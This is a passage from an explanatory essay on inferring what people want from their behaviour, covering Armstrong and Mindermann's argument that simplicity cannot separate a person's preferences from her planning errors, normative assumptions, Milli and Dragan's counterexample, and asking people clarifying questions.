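Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a person's wants and her planner. Running the planner on the wants reproduces her behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some absurd accounts come close to this minimum. One gives her no wants and a planner that lists what she does. Another says she wants whatever she does, including every slip of the tongue and missed train. Each needs only a few lines of code beyond the description of her behaviour. A programmer can turn "wants tea, chooses well" into "wants coffee, chooses badly" by adding one minus sign to the wants and another to the planner.

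Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record the details of a person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she will pay and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The case of tea and coffee doesn't depend on this conjecture, since the two minus signs add the same length to any account.

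Counting the program's running time as well doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the right account. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd accounts above, but not the coffee account, because a minus sign barely changes the length of either.

If a robot assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, the person could have preferences under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. This argument is limited because it treats every conceivable planner as a serious possibility. Nobody who met the tea drinker, for example, would seriously consider that she reliably picks what she likes least.

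### What a modest assumption buys

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, because they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, will make it possible to infer what people want.

One candidate assumption is that a person chooses similarly across tasks, including some where the learner knows what she wants. Suppose she answers 20 quiz questions for money and picks the paying answer 18 times. If she chooses drinks just as accurately, seeing her choose tea over coffee once makes it 90% likely that she prefers tea, starting from even odds. Seeing it three times makes it 99.9% likely. The assumption rules out that she prefers coffee but always chooses badly, because she would then have failed the quiz.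 Reddy and colleagues made a similar assumption, that people's beliefs about a game carry over from known tasks to new ones.

Even with known tasks, the learner has to assume that the money mattered to her and that she chooses drinks the way she answers quizzes. But a designer can examine these assumptions, and they are much weaker than a complete model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a learner that starts from the logistic rule and adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

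Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet either because she wants his money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call looks the same in both cases. An observer who could see whether she was attending to the cards or to Bob could tell which motive she had, but would need to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards.

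Newer work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In Lang and Forré's 2025 model, the ratings a person gives under different known beliefs can reveal what she wants, but only if her wishes stay the same while her beliefs change.

### Choosing a reading in practice

A designer who doesn't know which reading is right can let the learner hold several at once and update their probabilities, as the robot did when it weighed a rule about the wine glass against doubt about its skill. This takes more computation, and it works only if the right reading is among them and the learner tries actions for which the readings predict different feedback, such as the third route at the junction.

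Testing readings on feedback held back from training is cheaper, since it needs no new behaviour from the learner. But Milli and Dragan prove that the reading that predicts people better can be worse at inferring what they want. Their example, put into words, has nine people whose wishes the researchers know:

| What they want | How many nod | How many shrug | How many frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 1 | 0 |
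| Pavement | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these proportions exactly. The other wrongly predicts that people who want pavement shrug two times in three. The recorded signals are four times as probable under the accurate model. If the learner starts from even odds, a shrug leaves them even under the accurate model but implies a two-in-three chance of pavement under the wrong one. Two of the three people who shrugged did want pavement, so the wrong model gives the nine true wishes a joint probability of 14.8%, against 12.5% for the accurate model. The wrong model's error happens to compensate for the starting odds, which were also wrong because six of the nine people wanted pavement.

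Something similar may happen outside invented examples. In Wang's 2026 study of people pushing a robot to correct it, the comparisons that worked best for inferring people's goals were not the ones noted for predicting their corrections. Where possible, designers should therefore hold back some tasks where people's wishes are known, and score each reading by how often it recovers those wishes. Most data sets contain no such tasks, but adding a few takes little work compared with collecting the rest.

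The learner can also ask the person questions. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot check its idea of the options with her when her choice looks odd. Asking "Did you know about the third route?" would prevent the worst error at the junction, and the answer is a fact she can easily supply. Her answers about what she meant or wants are less reliable, because the learner has to interpret them too. Like an annotator's answers, they may depend on the wording of the question or change when someone asks again. They deserve some weight, but a learner that treats them as certain is again relying on an untested feedback model.
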